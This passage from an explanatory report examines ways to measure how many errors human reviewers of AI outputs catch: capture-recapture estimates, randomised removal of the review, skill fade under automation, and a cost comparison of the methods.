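*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in real software inspections and found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, a conference paper, concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

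False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If five of the second reviewer's 30 findings are not errors, and the first reviewer did not report them, the corrected total is 40 × 25 ÷ 20 = 50. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares such findings to "ghosts", the nonexistent animals that biologists record when they misread a genetic sample. The estimate will also be too high if the reviewers describe the same error differently and nobody realises it is the same one.

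Pairing a person with an AI reviewer creates a further problem because they often look for different things. If the AI mostly reports spelling mistakes and the person mostly reports missing facts, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a very high estimate of unseen errors. Estimating each error type separately would reduce this distortion.

The two lists show what each reviewer added, even if the estimate is unreliable. In the example, the first reviewer found 20 errors that the second did not, and the second found 10 that the first did not. If those 10 are real errors and there are no other checks, dropping the second reviewer would let them through.

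For AI reviewers, Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a statement and, separately, about its opposite. For example, one statement might say that a number is smaller than another, and the other that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, both must have accepted a false one. The method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot expose a mistake that both models make consistently.

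### Removing the check at random

The most direct method is to remove the check from some of the work and compare the results, as the MASAI trial did with the second reading of most mammograms. A company randomly assigns each case to a workflow with or without the reviewer, so that the difficult cases do not all end up with the reviewer. Auditors who do not know which group a case belongs to then examine the finished work, and the company compares the rates of remaining errors.

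In the invented example of 1,000 AI outputs, 16 errors (1.6%) escaped with a human reviewer and 40 (4.0%) escaped without one. A company would need about 740 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large with the usual two-sided 5% test. It would expect about 12 escaped errors in the group with a reviewer and 30 in the group without.

Trials must be far larger when the harm is rare. If both rates were a hundred times lower, the company would need about 76,000 cases per group. It can also take more cases to show that little is lost than to show that something is lost. If the true rate is 1.6% with or without the reviewer, the company would need about 2,500 cases per group to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point.

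These figures assume that the auditors find every escaped error. If they find only 60%, the apparent rates fall to 0.96% and 2.4%, and the trial needs about 1,250 cases per group. The problem would be worse if the auditors missed the same kinds of errors as the AI, because the audit would then overlook the errors that the human reviewer had been catching.

If the trial finds a difference, the company still has to decide whether to keep the reviewer. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved per case by the increase in escaped errors per case. If the review takes 10 minutes and dropping it raises the rate of escaped errors from 1.6% to 4.0%, dropping it saves time only if an escaped error takes less than about 417 minutes, or seven hours, to fix. Some errors, such as a missed cancer, cause harm that nobody would want to express in hours.

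A safer alternative is to keep the reviewer on every case and record what they find before anyone corrects it. Those findings are the errors that would have escaped without the review, and the company never has to release them. But this does not show whether people earlier in the process would work differently without a reviewer. They might become more careful, or their standards might slip without the reviewer's comments. To find out, the company would have to remove the reviewer from whole teams for months. That test needs more cases because errors within a team tend to be alike.

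Randomly removing a check can also reveal that it exists in name only. If a reviewer approves everything without reading it, errors will get through at about the same rate with or without the review.

### Skills that fade when people stop using them

A trial that lasts a few months mostly tests reviewers who learned their jobs before AI arrived. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge was concerned with what happens later. She was writing about industrial plants where machines did the routine work and people watched them, ready to take over if something went wrong.

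Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, quotes the main steps of the argument that automation takes away the practice people need to supervise it, and applies them to AI agents. People lose skills they do not use, and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. They develop that knowledge by doing the work and seeing the results, so classroom training is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated process can rely on skills from their earlier jobs, but the next generation will not have had those jobs.

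Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for rare faults. Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens. An alarm could detect the faults instead, but someone would then have to notice if the alarm failed. Making the operator keep a log would not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

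The point about attention may apply less to reviewers, who get a new document each time, than to someone watching a dial. The point about skill has some support. After their centres introduced AI, doctors found fewer growths in the colonoscopies they did without it, although a heavier workload might explain the drop. In flight simulators, pilots used to automation kept their physical flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. That is discouraging for reviewers, whose work is nearly all thinking. The argument stops mattering for any task on which AI becomes so reliable that nobody needs to take over.

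Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, turn the concern about skill into a mathematical model. It describes an organisation whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Their joint ability to tell errors from good work, written *d′*, depends on three sources of evidence:

(d′)² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker

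Staff lose skill over time unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation knows this and chooses the spending that minimises its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors, so the results do not depend on managers being careless or passing the harm on to others. Gan and Gan compare three checkers of different quality, with staff wrongly flagging 5% of good work in each case.

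| Automated checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the intermediate checker, for example, basic evidence contributes 0.25, skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25. The total is 8.96, so *d′* is about 2.99, which corresponds to catching 91.1% of errors. When the checker fails, only 2.71 remains, *d′* falls to about 1.65, and the staff catch half of the errors.

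The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. This can still be sensible, because over a long period that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During breakdowns, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation that has to catch errors even during breakdowns would need to keep more skill than the cheapest policy provides. In the model, ensuring that staff can always catch at least half of errors adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

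Retraining after a breakdown may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, their skill has to start about 37% above it.

Gan and Gan chose the parameters behind all these figures, so the figures illustrate how the mechanism could work, not how large it is in any real office. The mechanism also requires skill to become less useful as the checker improves. In the model, this holds if staff wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of good work, or if the checker and basic evidence alone would catch at least half of the errors. This condition might fail in a real office where the software flags odd entries that only an expert can interpret. The model also assumes that people realise when the checker has failed, and that the three sources of evidence are independent. If the staff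 and the checker miss the same errors, their contributions cannot simply be added, for the same reason that two checks that each catch 80% of errors may together let through 14% instead of 4%.

An employer could test for this loss by regularly switching off the AI and giving reviewers new work with planted errors. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would reveal a large shortfall but not the gradual loss from one period to the next. So they propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing the teams with and without it. Some regulators already require practice. US nuclear reactor operators, for example, must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status.

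### What each method costs and which errors it finds

The main cost is expert time. The table assumes that a full review takes 30 minutes.

| Method | Rough cost | Error types it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of corrections | A minute or two per correction | All six, if somebody notices them | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Planted errors | 100 hours to review 100 faulty and 100 clean items, plus the time to write the errors | Plain slips, omissions and wrong inputs | Errors that depend on knowledge the person planting them lacks |
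| Sample of approved work | 176 hours for 352 items | Wrong inputs, omissions and results that are implausible in context, if the expert can look beyond the file | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| Two blind reviewers | 100 hours for 100 items, instead of 50 | Any type that at least one reviewer can recognise | Errors that neither can recognise |
| Random removal | 740 hours to audit 1,480 items | Any type that the audit or later events reveal | Rare harms and slow losses of skill |

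The audit for a random removal trial would cost about $30,000 at $40 an hour, the rate Chohlas-Wood assumed for staff. A large audit firm or hospital could afford that, but a small company would probably do better with a log and a modest sample. Testing an AI reviewer costs far less. The 810 reviews that Shen and colleagues analysed cost about $33 in total, and Litvak's best-scoring model cost about four cents per planted error caught.

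All of these methods can easily miss cases where the AI was given the wrong task, because an expert who gets the same instructions may carefully check an answer that nobody needed. A company can reduce this problem by phoning the person who will use each sampled item and asking what they need it for.

Faults that make work hard to maintain may not cause trouble for months, so they need a different kind of test. A software team could time engineers as they add a feature to each of several changes written by other people, some reviewed by a person and some not.
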